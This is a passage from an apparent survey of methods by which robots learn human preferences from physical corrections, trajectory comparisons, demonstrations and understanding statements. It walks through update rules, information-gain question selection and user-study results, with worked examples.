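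The robot then plans the best trajectory under the new weights and follows it with impedance control. Losey and colleagues have it replan from the start of the task instead of from the arm's current position. If the plan always began at the current position, the arm would offer no resistance, and the person could not feel its planned path or tell whether it needed another push.

A simpler robot could adopt the corrected trajectory as its new plan without updating its weights. In a simulation with a laptop on the table, this robot changed its path only locally, and the person had to keep pushing it around the laptop. The robot that updated its weights followed the preferred path by itself after four corrections.

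### Learning from the whole push or from one feature

Because people push imprecisely, the robot has to decide how much of a push to learn from. Suppose an owner pushes the mug down. On features scaled from 0 to 1, the push raises closeness to the table by 0.30, tilt by 0.05 and closeness to the laptop by 0.10. With a learning rate of 1 and invented starting weights, the update gives the following result.

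| Feature | Weight before | Change in feature | New weight, all features updated | New weight, one feature updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | 0 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tilt of the mug | −0.50 | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Closeness to the laptop | −0.50 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

Under the all-features update, the robot learns to go lower but also becomes more willing to tilt the mug and pass near the laptop. If two more pushes changed the features by the same amounts, the laptop weight would shrink to −0.20. An owner who always pulls the mug slightly towards the laptop while lowering it must then make more corrections to undo what the robot learned by accident.

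Losey and colleagues instead assume that each push is meant to change one feature. In principle, the robot could work out how changing each weight would alter its best path, then pick the weight whose effect looks most like the push. This takes too long during a task, so they assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, and the person can adjust another feature with the next push.

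Which feature the robot updates depends on how the designer scales the features. If closeness to the laptop ran from 0 to 4, the same push would change it by 0.40, and the robot would update the weight on that feature and learn nothing about height. Losey and colleagues therefore normalise all features to the same sensitivity. The method also picks the wrong feature whenever a push accidentally changes another feature more than the intended one.

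### Tests with simulated and real people

Losey and colleagues compared the two updates in a simulation where a person wants a cup carried closer to the table. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both robots learned the correct weights. The researchers then made the pushes noisy and biased towards the person's own body. This person had to correct the all-features robot during 5.24 timesteps on average and the one-feature robot during 3.56. With the all-features robot, the person spent part of the task correcting its mistaken inference that the cup should be closer to them.

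In the first user study, ten people worked with a seven-joint arm, both when it learned from their pushes and when it used impedance control alone. The arm carried a cup and made one mistake per task, either tilting the cup, carrying it too high or passing over a laptop. Each task required learning only one weight, so the study could not compare the two updates. With the learning robot, people pushed for less time and with less total force, and the cup's path was closer to the desired one. Participants also answered a survey on a seven-point scale, where higher is better.

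| Participants' rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Little effort needed | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Robot collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Robot was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The first three differences are large and statistically significant, but people did not find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode". This is understandable, since a push can change the whole remaining path, while an arm under impedance control always returns to the same path. Being hard to predict is a drawback for a robot that moves close to people.

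The second study tested both updates with twelve people. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, updating one feature at a time led to more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature robot was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But the study found no significant difference in how long or how hard people pushed, so it did not clearly show that real users were spared the effort that simulated users were.

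In both studies, the researchers chose the objective and showed participants the desired motion beforehand, because they could not measure anyone's private preferences. The experiments therefore show that people can use pushes to communicate a goal they have been given, but not that a robot can find out what an owner wants when the owner has only a vague idea. Nearly all the participants also had technical backgrounds, and the robot had at most three easily understood features. Learning is harder when the robot has many features, or none that explains the push, and a later section discusses this problem. The method also doesn't handle preferences about timing. The section on how to move covers ways to learn path and speed separately.

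### Making corrections less ambiguous

*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) modifies an existing update rule so that the robot's estimate reaches the true weights for a wider range of human inputs, including noisy and biased ones. It treats the estimate as a system that changes each time the person acts, and uses Lyapunov analysis, a method from control theory for proving that a system settles at a particular point. In simulations and a user study, the modified rules gave more accurate estimates and less regret than other online learning methods.

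A person can also correct a robot by rearranging the scene around it. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. In their system, the robot's motion stays fixed and the person rearranges a virtual scene until that motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the system can attribute the correction to the laptop and not to those other changes.

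The researchers tested this with a cup next to the laptop, where the robot should avoid the laptop but not the cup. When they moved the robot, none of the models could identify which object mattered. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned something close to the true preference, while the others marked too wide an area as bad or missed the laptop entirely. The successful model relied on hand-built descriptions of where the robot's hand was relative to each object. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so we don't yet know whether owners would find it natural to make them.

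### Coactive learning: the correction only has to be better

The update rule used to learn from pushes comes from *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012), which introduced it as the Preference Perceptron, for any system that proposes something and receives a slightly better version in return. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied it to two robots, PR2 and Baxter. These robots learn between attempts, whereas Losey and colleagues' robot changes its behaviour during the current one.

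The robot first shows its planned trajectory in a simulator. The user can then pick a better one from a ranked list, move one point of the path on a screen, or hold Baxter's wrist and move the real arm, which becomes almost weightless. In each case, the robot adds the features of the improved trajectory to its weights and subtracts those of the trajectory it planned. Picking from a list is a comparison rather than a correction, and a later section covers combining the two.

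The user never has to show the best trajectory. Jain and colleagues only ask that the feedback close, on average, some fraction κ of the gap between the robot's trajectory and the best one. For example, if the robot's path is worth 4 to the user, the best path is worth 10 and κ is 0.25, the user's correction should be worth at least 5.5 on average. Under this condition, the robot's average regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

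1/(κ√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T)/(κT)

Each ξ measures how far the feedback in that round fell short of the condition. If it never falls short, the second term is zero and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. This is the same rate as for methods that learn from optimal demonstrations, although less helpful feedback (a smaller κ) makes the bound larger. If the feedback keeps falling short by the same amount, the second term never shrinks, so a consistent bias weakens the guarantee much more than random mistakes do. The guarantee is about how good the robot's trajectories are, not whether its weights are correct.

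Jain and colleagues tested the method on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks. They described objects by properties such as fragile, sharp, liquid or electronic, and the robot learned a weight for each pair of properties. The robot can therefore apply what it learns about carrying water near a laptop to other liquids and electronic devices. They assumed the robot already knew each object's properties. To measure success, they compared the robot's ranking of trajectories with expert ratings.

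A robot trained on similar tasks started out better on new ones than a robot without that training, but the two did equally well after enough feedback. New tasks were hardest when both the object and its surroundings had changed. The method also did much better than an online version of maximum margin planning, which treats every correction as the best possible trajectory. Users' corrections were only partial improvements, so that version accumulated contradictory examples.

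### Keeping track of uncertainty

Both versions of the update give the robot a single set of weights, with no record of how reliable each weight is. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes the arm away from a laptop near a table. The push moves the arm away from both, so the robot learns to avoid both, although the person might not mind it crossing the table. A robot that tracked this reliability would treat its weight for the laptop as well established and its weight for the table as still in doubt.

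They achieve this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the person's weights, which may drift a little between corrections, and each measurement is the list of feature totals along the corrected trajectory. The update becomes

w ← w + K(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

The matrix K replaces the learning rate α, and the robot recalculates it for every correction. It depends on the robot's current uncertainty P, on the noise N in people's corrections, and on H, which describes how much the features of the best path change when the weights change. With a single weight that does not drift, the formulas are

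K = PH/(H²P + N), then P ← (1 − KH)P

If P, H and N all start at 1, the first correction has a K of 1/2 and cuts the uncertainty, P, to 1/2. The second has a K of 1/3 and cuts P to 1/3, so each correction counts for less as the robot becomes more certain. But if the laptop is so far away that its weight doesn't affect the path, H is 0, so K is also 0. P then stays at 1, which reflects that the robot has learned nothing about the laptop.

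During teaching, the robot can use this to choose, before the person does anything, a starting position or virtual scene in which the next correction will reduce its uncertainty most. When nobody is there to correct it, the robot can consider its best estimate of the weights and the values one standard deviation either side, and plan for the worst of them. In the example, it would keep away from the table until someone showed that crossing it was fine.

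The method assumes that the person is trying to show the best trajectory, a stronger assumption than the one in coactive learning. Losey and O'Malley therefore tested it on a simulated user who broke that assumption by moving only the worst point of the path towards where it should be. The robots with a Kalman filter still learned faster than one with the Preference Perceptron. Choosing the scenes helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and another poorly. Losey and O'Malley did not test the method with real people.

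### Several pushes with one purpose

All these methods treat each correction as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong when two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. The first push sends one arm in the right direction but squeezes or stretches the bag, and the second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation concludes that the person doesn't care about the bag.

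Their method scores the whole sequence of K corrections under each candidate set of weights:

score = Σ δᴷ⁻ⁱ R(trajectory after correction i) − γ × (total squared effort)

The sum runs over the corrections. With δ below 1, later trajectories count more, but earlier ones still matter because people don't usually crush the bag just to fix the path sooner. The effort term lowers the probability of weights under which some of the pushes would be pointless. To turn the score into a probability, the robot compares it with the best score that any sequence of K pushes could achieve under the same weights. Finding that best sequence is slow, so the robot computes it in advance for a limited set of candidates, which lets it update its beliefs after every push.

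Nine people corrected the two arms in five trials each, and the robot had to identify the assigned objective from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it reasoned about the sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final trajectory, and 31%, about chance, when it treated the pushes as independent. In a browser simulation with 15 people and one robot, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence because people could fix everything. With two robots, it was much less informative. Sequences therefore matter most when a person cannot correct everything at once, and the bag was a deliberately difficult case of this kind.

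### When people decide to intervene

If nobody pushes the robot, the corrected and planned trajectories are identical and the update leaves every weight unchanged. The robot therefore learns nothing from the time an owner spends watching without objecting, or from when they decide to step in. Two papers from 2026 look for information in that timing.

Both use data from 120 people who each supervised a robot arm for an hour while it put blocks into matching coloured holes. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour. It followed preset paths, but the researchers told participants that it was learning from their corrections. They also told participants that they would earn a bonus for each success, though everyone received the full bonus.

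In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) first studied what makes people intervene. They trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would step in, using seven measures of the arm's motion, such as its direction, its efficiency and how clearly it revealed its target. It predicted interventions better than a network that used only the path's efficiency, the measure they took from the usual noisily rational model. No single measure explained most of the improvement. Removing the distance to the target improved the predictions, which may mean that people pay more attention to how the arm is moving than to how far it has to go.

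They then tested whether timing helps a robot work out where the person wants the block. At the start of a correction, the robot knows where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they began to move it. Adding the timing improved its guess, except when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the path. Once the person had let go, timing added nothing, because people usually released the gripper very close to the right hole. Timing is therefore useful for responding before the person has finished the correction.

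Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 of these corrections, all from the first 90% of the planned path, to learn how people value the arm's behaviour. They turned each correction into statements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. They assumed that the corrected motion after the intervention was better than what the robot had planned to do. For the behaviour before the intervention, they tried two hypotheses. One was that it gets steadily worse until the person steps in, and the other was that it improves to a peak and then gets worse. They trained neural networks to agree with these statements and tested them on inferring the correct target and forecasting how many seconds remained before the person would intervene.

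The results below come from the runs used to choose the models' settings. The goal error measures how far the robot's probabilities for the possible targets are from the correct ones, so zero is perfect.

| Statements used for learning | Goal error | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole correction better than whole planned remainder | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Correction better than plan at each of 30 matched points | 0.073 | 1.18 |
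| Behaviour gets steadily worse before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour improves, then gets worse | 0.239 | 1.11 |

The way people corrected the arm was most useful for finding the target, and the period before they stepped in was most useful for forecasting. Wang and Fitzgerald combined the second and third kinds of statement, keeping a separate value function for each. In the final comparison, the combination did well on both tasks, though not significantly better than the best single method on either. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Linear value functions, which most methods for learning from corrections use, had a goal error above 1.5 in every version.

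These results fall well short of showing that a robot can learn an owner's taste. Wang and Fitzgerald used the correct targets to train the value functions, and an owner's robot would not have that information. Everyone also had the same task of putting blocks into matching holes, which probably makes it easier to generalise from one person to another than it would be with a personal preference, such as the height of a mug. The learned values have not yet been used to control a robot, so nobody knows whether they would reduce the number of corrections people make.

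Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use interventions to change what a machine does in simulated driving and robot manipulation. Their system shows the person where the machine is about to go, so that they can intervene before it reaches a dangerous state. It assumes that the person would prefer the same corrective action in the next few predicted states. Applying the correction to too few states misses some dangerous ones, while applying it to too many includes states where it no longer fits. The system needed fewer human demonstrations than earlier methods, but it trains a policy directly without estimating a reward, so the robot has no reward weights to reuse when planning a different task.

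## Learning from comparisons, questions and spoken statements

A robot that learns from corrections has to wait until its owner notices a mistake and moves its arm to correct it. A robot that learns from comparisons can instead ask the owner to compare two trajectories, chosen so that the answer settles something it is unsure about. The owner can also say what they are judging, and the robot can tell them what it has understood so far.

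### From a choice to the weights

The noisily rational model gives the probability of each answer. With only two trajectories to choose from, its normalising sum has two terms, and the probability that the person picks τ₁ over τ₂ becomes

P(τ₁ preferred | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂))))

This choice probability is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the person picks either trajectory with probability 0.5. The person picks the better one with probability 0.73 if its reward is one unit higher, and 0.95 if it is three units higher. The robot learns from the answer by using this likelihood in Bayes' theorem, as it does with demonstrations. A robot that keeps only one estimate can instead follow the gradient of the log-likelihood. This gradient points in the same direction as the correction update, from the features of the rejected trajectory to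 those of the chosen one.

The example used for demonstrations has three paths and two possible owners, one relaxed and one cautious. Path A is short and passes close to the laptop, C is long and stays clear of it, and B lies in between. If the robot asks the owner to choose between A and C, a relaxed owner picks C with probability 0.55 and a cautious owner with probability 0.93. If the two types of owner are equally likely beforehand, the answer "C" raises the probability that the owner is cautious from 0.5 to 0.63, and the answer "A" lowers it to 0.13.

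### Why one answer teaches so little

Information theory measures what an answer teaches in bits, where one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, restate a classical result: a robot that chooses its own questions gains at most one bit per answer on average. Suppose the person never makes a mistake, and the candidates that predict the answer τ₁ have a combined probability of m. The answer τ₁ then carries −log₂ m bits and the answer τ₂ carries −log₂(1 − m), so the robot can expect

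−m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when m is one half. A single unlikely answer can provide more than 1 bit. If m is 1/8, the answer τ₁ provides three bits, but the robot gets it only one time in eight, and the average over both answers is 0.54 bits.

Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about ten questions, even if the person answers every one correctly. Mirenzi and Admoni show that the number of questions needed for a close estimate grows at least in proportion to the number of features.

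### Choosing the next question

Working out the best sequence of questions in advance is computationally intractable in general, so robots usually choose only the best next question and repeat this after each answer. Volume removal, an established method, looks for a question whose possible answers the robot predicts to be equally likely. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that showing the person the same trajectory twice is an optimal question under this method, because either copy is equally likely to be picked, even though the answer reveals nothing about the person's preferences.

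They replaced it with expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights, which is high when the person would find the choice hard. The best question is one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can easily give. For the mug, with even odds between the two owners, the possible questions compare as follows.

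| Question | Relaxed owner picks the second path | Cautious owner picks the second path | Robot's forecast | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| A or C | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| B or C | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| C or an identical C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal ranks the last two rows highest, although the robot learns least from them. Information gain selects A or C, but even that question yields only 0.15 bits because, under the model, a relaxed owner answers it almost at random.

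Because there are infinitely many candidate weights and trajectories, Bıyık and colleagues averaged over sampled weights and searched 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four of their simulated environments. They then put 15 questions from each method, in random order, to 15 people in two simulated tasks and to 12 people watching a real Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and a seven-joint arm. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart with these questions, and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

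The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. If the designer assigns each question a penalty in bits, the robot should stop once no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, because later questions cannot be expected to make up for the loss from asking another one. But the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth, and Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule only with simulated users.

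### Demonstrations first, then questions

A robot that starts with no idea of the owner's preferences wastes many of its early questions on behaviour that nobody would want. DemPref, introduced by Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, avoids this by asking for a demonstration first. The demonstration sets the prior over the weights:

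prior(w) ∝ exp(β w · Φ(demonstration))

With several demonstrations, the robot adds up their features to form the prior, which comparisons then refine through the logistic likelihood. The weight vector has length at most 1, and β was only 0.02 in most of the experiments, so the robot treated demonstrations as very rough evidence. The formula for the prior leaves out the normalising sum Z(w), which saves a great deal of computation. As a result, the prior favours any weights that give the demonstration a high score, even if they score other trajectories higher.

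Even a skilful demonstration can mislead, because people may not want a robot to behave as they do. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they themselves drove. A comparison avoids this problem because the person judges the robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that, when the robot selects questions by information gain, asking for demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The robot can choose better questions after seeing a demonstration, while a demonstration is equally informative whenever it is given. In their simulations, asking for demonstrations first was consistently but only slightly better.

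Having a demonstration at all helped much more. Palan and colleagues simulated a car on a motorway, a lunar lander and a Fetch arm reaching for a goal, and measured how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones in direction. With one demonstration, ten questions gave as good an estimate as 30 questions without one for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm. (They describe runs of 25 questions, so the first two figures are presumably extrapolations.) Three demonstrations were better than one for the lander and, early on, for the car, but worse for the arm. They explain that good demonstrations are harder to give with an arm, and that several poor ones make the robot confident in the wrong region of possible weights.

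In a user study of DemPref, 15 people taught a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while keeping its gripper low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it twice, once with Bayesian IRL from five demonstrations and once with DemPref from one demonstration and 15 questions. They steered the arm with a keyboard, and many struggled. The researchers then tested both learned rewards in rearranged scenes. Participants judged that the robot did the task better when trained with DemPref, and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both).

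The IRL robot often did not try to reach the goal. It had put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one test scene the block stood closer to the arm, so staying put scored better than reaching past it. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training scenes would have helped IRL. The study therefore shows that questions can make up for a few poor demonstrations in a single scene, a realistic situation in a home, but not that questions work better than demonstrations in general.

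Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in every question, replacing it whenever the person preferred another option. This guarantees that at least one option is reasonable. In simulation, it helped most when the original demonstration was poor. They also found that ranking three options taught the robot as much as picking the best of five.

### Learning from all three kinds of feedback

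DemPref has no place for a push on the arm. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, include corrections by turning every kind of feedback into comparisons:

- For a demonstration, the method generates slightly deformed copies of the path and assumes that the person prefers the original to each copy.

- For a correction, it assumes that the corrected stretch is better than both the robot's original stretch and deformed copies of the correction.

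- For a comparison, it uses the person's choice as it stands.

The likelihood of each statement has the same logistic form, so the method can add up the errors on all the statements and train one reward model. That model is a neural network and needs no predefined features. The method trains three such networks, and when their predictions differ on which of two trajectories is better, that comparison is a good question for the robot to ask.

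Mehta and Losey see demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as complementary. A demonstration outlines the whole task, including parts the robot would not have asked about. A correction refines one stretch of the motion. Comparisons suit the late stage, when the robot's attempts are all roughly right and the person only has to rank them.

In a simulation with six interactions per run, two of each of the three kinds led to lower regret than any combination of one or two kinds. This mix also did about as well as a method that knew the relevant features in advance. Part of its advantage may come from timing. The simulated person gave all the demonstrations before the robot learned anything, but gave each correction in response to the robot's latest attempt. Mehta and Losey attribute the good results of corrections alone to this difference.

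Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm one of three tasks, such as carrying a cup low over a table. The unified method had lower regret than two other reward-learning methods on all three tasks, but it significantly beat behaviour cloning on only one. The study did not test the method with only one kind of feedback, so it does not show that real people teach better by mixing kinds. The participants did not significantly prefer mixing them either.

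In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) argue that comparing a demonstration only with nearby paths discards information, because a good demonstration is also better than most very different paths. Their algorithm, LEOPARD, instead assumes that the person prefers a demonstration to everything the learner has done so far. This also lets it use failed demonstrations, which it ranks below the learner's own behaviour. With limited feedback, LEOPARD outperformed the standard approach of learning from demonstrations and then fine-tuning on comparisons, and combining kinds of feedback often helped. But all the feedback in these tests came from simulations, and the algorithm retrains the learner by trial and error, which is slow and potentially unsafe next to a person.

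### The person as a teacher

All these methods treat the person as a source of data. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game between the person and the robot, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both players act and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The person therefore benefits from behaving informatively, and the robot from working out what the behaviour means. In a simple version, the person first gives a demonstration and the robot then acts alone.

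*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is teaching it. In the paper's example, a person can reach a goal over grass or along a pavement, and the robot has to infer whether walking on grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person, who just pursues the goal, is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

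Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. The robot concludes that grass is forbidden with probability 2/3 if it assumes the person is literal, and with certainty if it assumes the person is pedagogic. If grass is allowed and the person was literal and just happened to take the pavement, the robot that assumed a pedagogic person is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

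Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. If the robot responds as well as possible to the person it assumes, and a pedagogic person teaches a literal robot at least as well as a literal person does, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot

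Overlooking somebody's teaching is therefore never worse than seeing teaching where there is none.

The next test used recordings of 60 people who walked through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which might lose them points. The literal robot was at least as accurate as the pedagogic one, even with people who had been told that a learner would watch them, which removed half of the argument for a pedagogic robot. One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people in the teaching condition. When that mixture of people was simulated, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed, but this did not explain the whole difference.

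Milli and Dragan show that one model of people can predict behaviour better than another and still lead to worse inferences about the reward function. For example, a model might badly underestimate how often people make a move that only one reward function can explain. It would predict behaviour poorly, but the robot would still infer the right reward function whenever someone made that move. Designers who choose a model by how well it predicts actions may therefore choose the wrong one.

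People also differ in skill. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) defines expertise as how well a person's choices serve their own objective, and represents it by the amount of randomness in the noisily rational model. The robot estimates this randomness and the reward weights together. It either updates a probability for each pair of values in a fixed list or searches all possible values for the best pair. In simulation, its errors were on average about a hundred times smaller than when it assumed incorrect preferences and expertise.

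The comparison is against wrong assumptions, which makes the method look better than it is. The robot can also measure expertise only relative to an assumed scale for the weights, since choices alone don't separate the two. Expertise here means a lack of random error, so the owner who always swings wide would look like a skilled teacher.

### Telling the teacher what the robot has understood

The one-bit limit applies to a robot that doesn't know the answer to its own question. A teacher who knows the right answer can construct a comparison that rules out three quarters of the remaining candidates, which provides two bits of information. In simulations by Mirenzi and Admoni, a perfectly informed teacher needed about half as many rounds as a robot choosing its own questions.

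To choose such comparisons, the teacher has to know what the robot has already learned, which is difficult to judge from outside. Bıyık and colleagues cite follow-up research by Habibian and colleagues reporting that easy questions can make people underestimate what the robot has learned. Judging this is even harder when several people teach the same robot. For example, one family member may teach it where the mug goes after another has already done so.

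Mirenzi and Admoni let the robot correct the teacher's idea of what it has learned by making an "understanding statement". The robot shows two arrangements and marks the one it believes the teacher prefers. It models what this particular teacher thinks the robot knows, and selects the statement that corrects as many of the teacher's outdated beliefs as possible. A simpler version summarises the robot's average belief.

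With 20 features and four simulated teachers taking turns, the robot needed about 22 rounds without statements, 19 with the tailored ones, and 16 if every teacher always knew exactly what the robot had learned. The simple summaries did not help with that many features. A robot asking its own questions needed about 32 rounds.

They also tested this online with 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. Tailored statements brought the robot's final estimate closer to the true preferences than no statements or simple summaries did, but the effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations). Part of that gain came from the simulated teacher's turns. When the researchers counted only the gain from participants' own teaching, tailored statements were no longer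 significantly better than summaries.

The study also included rounds in which the robot asked the questions, but the paper does not analyse them. The claim that teaching works better than questioning therefore still depends on simulated teachers who know the target exactly. Participants could see a picture of the correct arrangement, whereas an owner often discovers a preference only after seeing the options.

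### Are questions a burden, and are the answers reliable?

Owners may not want a robot that keeps asking questions, and the DemPref study partly supports this concern. Although participants struggled with the keyboard, they did not find DemPref significantly easier than giving five demonstrations (p = 0.30). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants spent more than 11 minutes waiting for 15 questions, and several complained. One also found it hard to tell how the options were supposed to differ. Faster computation and better question selection address these complaints, but watching and judging two motions still takes time. Participants wanted to use the system again anyway, which suggests that people accept some questions if the robot then does what they want. However, they had taught the robot for only about half an hour, so their answers are weak evidence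 of how an owner would feel after months.

Inconsistent answers slow learning, but the estimate still converges. If a person answers wrongly at random one time in five, each answer provides at most 0.28 bits of information, so the robot needs about three and a half times as many questions as with a perfect respondent. Bıyık and colleagues found that offering the answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers in simulation, because respondents no longer had to guess between options they could hardly distinguish.

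Averaging does not help when the inconsistency is not random. If an owner judges one pair by speed and the next by carefulness, there may be no single set of weights that fits the answers. The experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features in plain language before asking them any questions, so that their answers would be consistent.

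### Comparing one quality at a time

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this cause of inconsistency by letting people name qualities in ordinary language, such as speed or hygiene, and pick the better attempt for each one instead of the better attempt overall. People find the overall choice hard when, for example, a robot handles a slice of toast hygienically with a spatula but drops it, and on another attempt delivers it safely with its bare gripper.

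The method trains one reward model that takes a video and the name of a quality and returns a score. The training applies the logistic likelihood to each quality separately. The method then trains a policy to reproduce the recorded behaviour given that behaviour's scores. To get good behaviour, the user gives the policy high scores as input. Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm, comparing it with behaviour cloning and with the same method trained on overall preferences.

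| Task | Behaviour cloning | Overall preferences | Separate qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 15% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the chosen bowl | 33% | 19% | 81% |

The figures are success rates over 20 attempts per method and task. In three of the tasks, the version with overall preferences had at least as many labels, so the improvement from using separate qualities does not come from having more labels. For the shorts, the version with overall preferences had fewer, because collecting as many would have cost too much. Each label about a separate quality took a little over half as long to collect as an overall preference, since the person watches a pair of videos once and answers several questions about it. For the toast, people gave 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs and used 41 different names for qualities.

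Keeping the qualities apart can also help the robot produce combinations missing from its training examples. In a simulated task, those examples included fast and slow ways of putting a nut on the left peg, but only slow ways of putting it on the right one. When asked to use the right peg quickly, the robot took about 253 time steps, compared with 392 for the version trained on overall preferences. Users can also change what they ask for without retraining the robot.

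People chose their own qualities only in the toast task; the researchers fixed the list for the other three tasks. The policy accepts only the qualities it was trained on, so adding a new one requires more training. The method also doesn't learn how much speed a user would give up for more care. The weights in IRL are meant to capture that trade-off, but here the user has to settle it by choosing which scores to ask for.

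## Preferences about what to do and how to move

In Torne and colleagues' toast task, picking up the slice with a spatula is a task-level choice, because it concerns which object the robot uses, while delivering the slice quickly is a motion-level choice. Most chores involve both kinds of choice, and a robot has to plan them differently.

Suppose a robot has to clear six items from a table after dinner while a guest is still sitting there with a laptop. Each item can go in the dishwasher or the sink. The owner wants the robot to take the glasses before the plates, keep the glasses level and move slowly near the guest.

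To choose the order and the destinations, the robot needs to know where each item is and what its hand is holding. The 720 orders and 64 combinations of destinations make 46,080 plans, which a planner can search for the best sequence of steps. To carry one glass, the robot needs its joint positions and velocities and its distances from the laptop and the guest. A five-second carry with a planned point every tenth of a second has 50 points with seven joint angles each, and the planner adjusts these 350 numbers together until the motion scores well.

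| | What to do | How to move |
|---|---|---|
| State | Where each item is, what the hand holds | Joint positions and velocities, distances to people and objects |
| Actions | Pick up, put down, wipe | Torques at the joints |
| Time between decisions | Several seconds or more | A small fraction of a second |
| Planner | Search over sequences of steps | Numerical optimisation of a path |
| Example of a preference | Glasses before plates | Slowly near the guest |

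A single planner could choose torques for the whole chore, but at 100 decisions a second, ten minutes of clearing would take 60,000 decisions. The preference about glasses and plates affects only the few moments when the robot picks its next item. Researchers therefore often fix one level, either what to do or how to move, and learn the other.

### Learning path and speed separately

In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) take the task as given and learn how a person wants the robot to carry an object. They use one linear reward for the shape of the path and another for the speed along it, because optimising both at once has side effects. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every time step it spends low over the table and takes ten steps a second. Crossing the table in two seconds yields 20 and crossing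 in four yields 40, so the robot moves slowly, although the person only wanted a low path. Conversely, a reward for high speed makes the optimiser choose longer paths.

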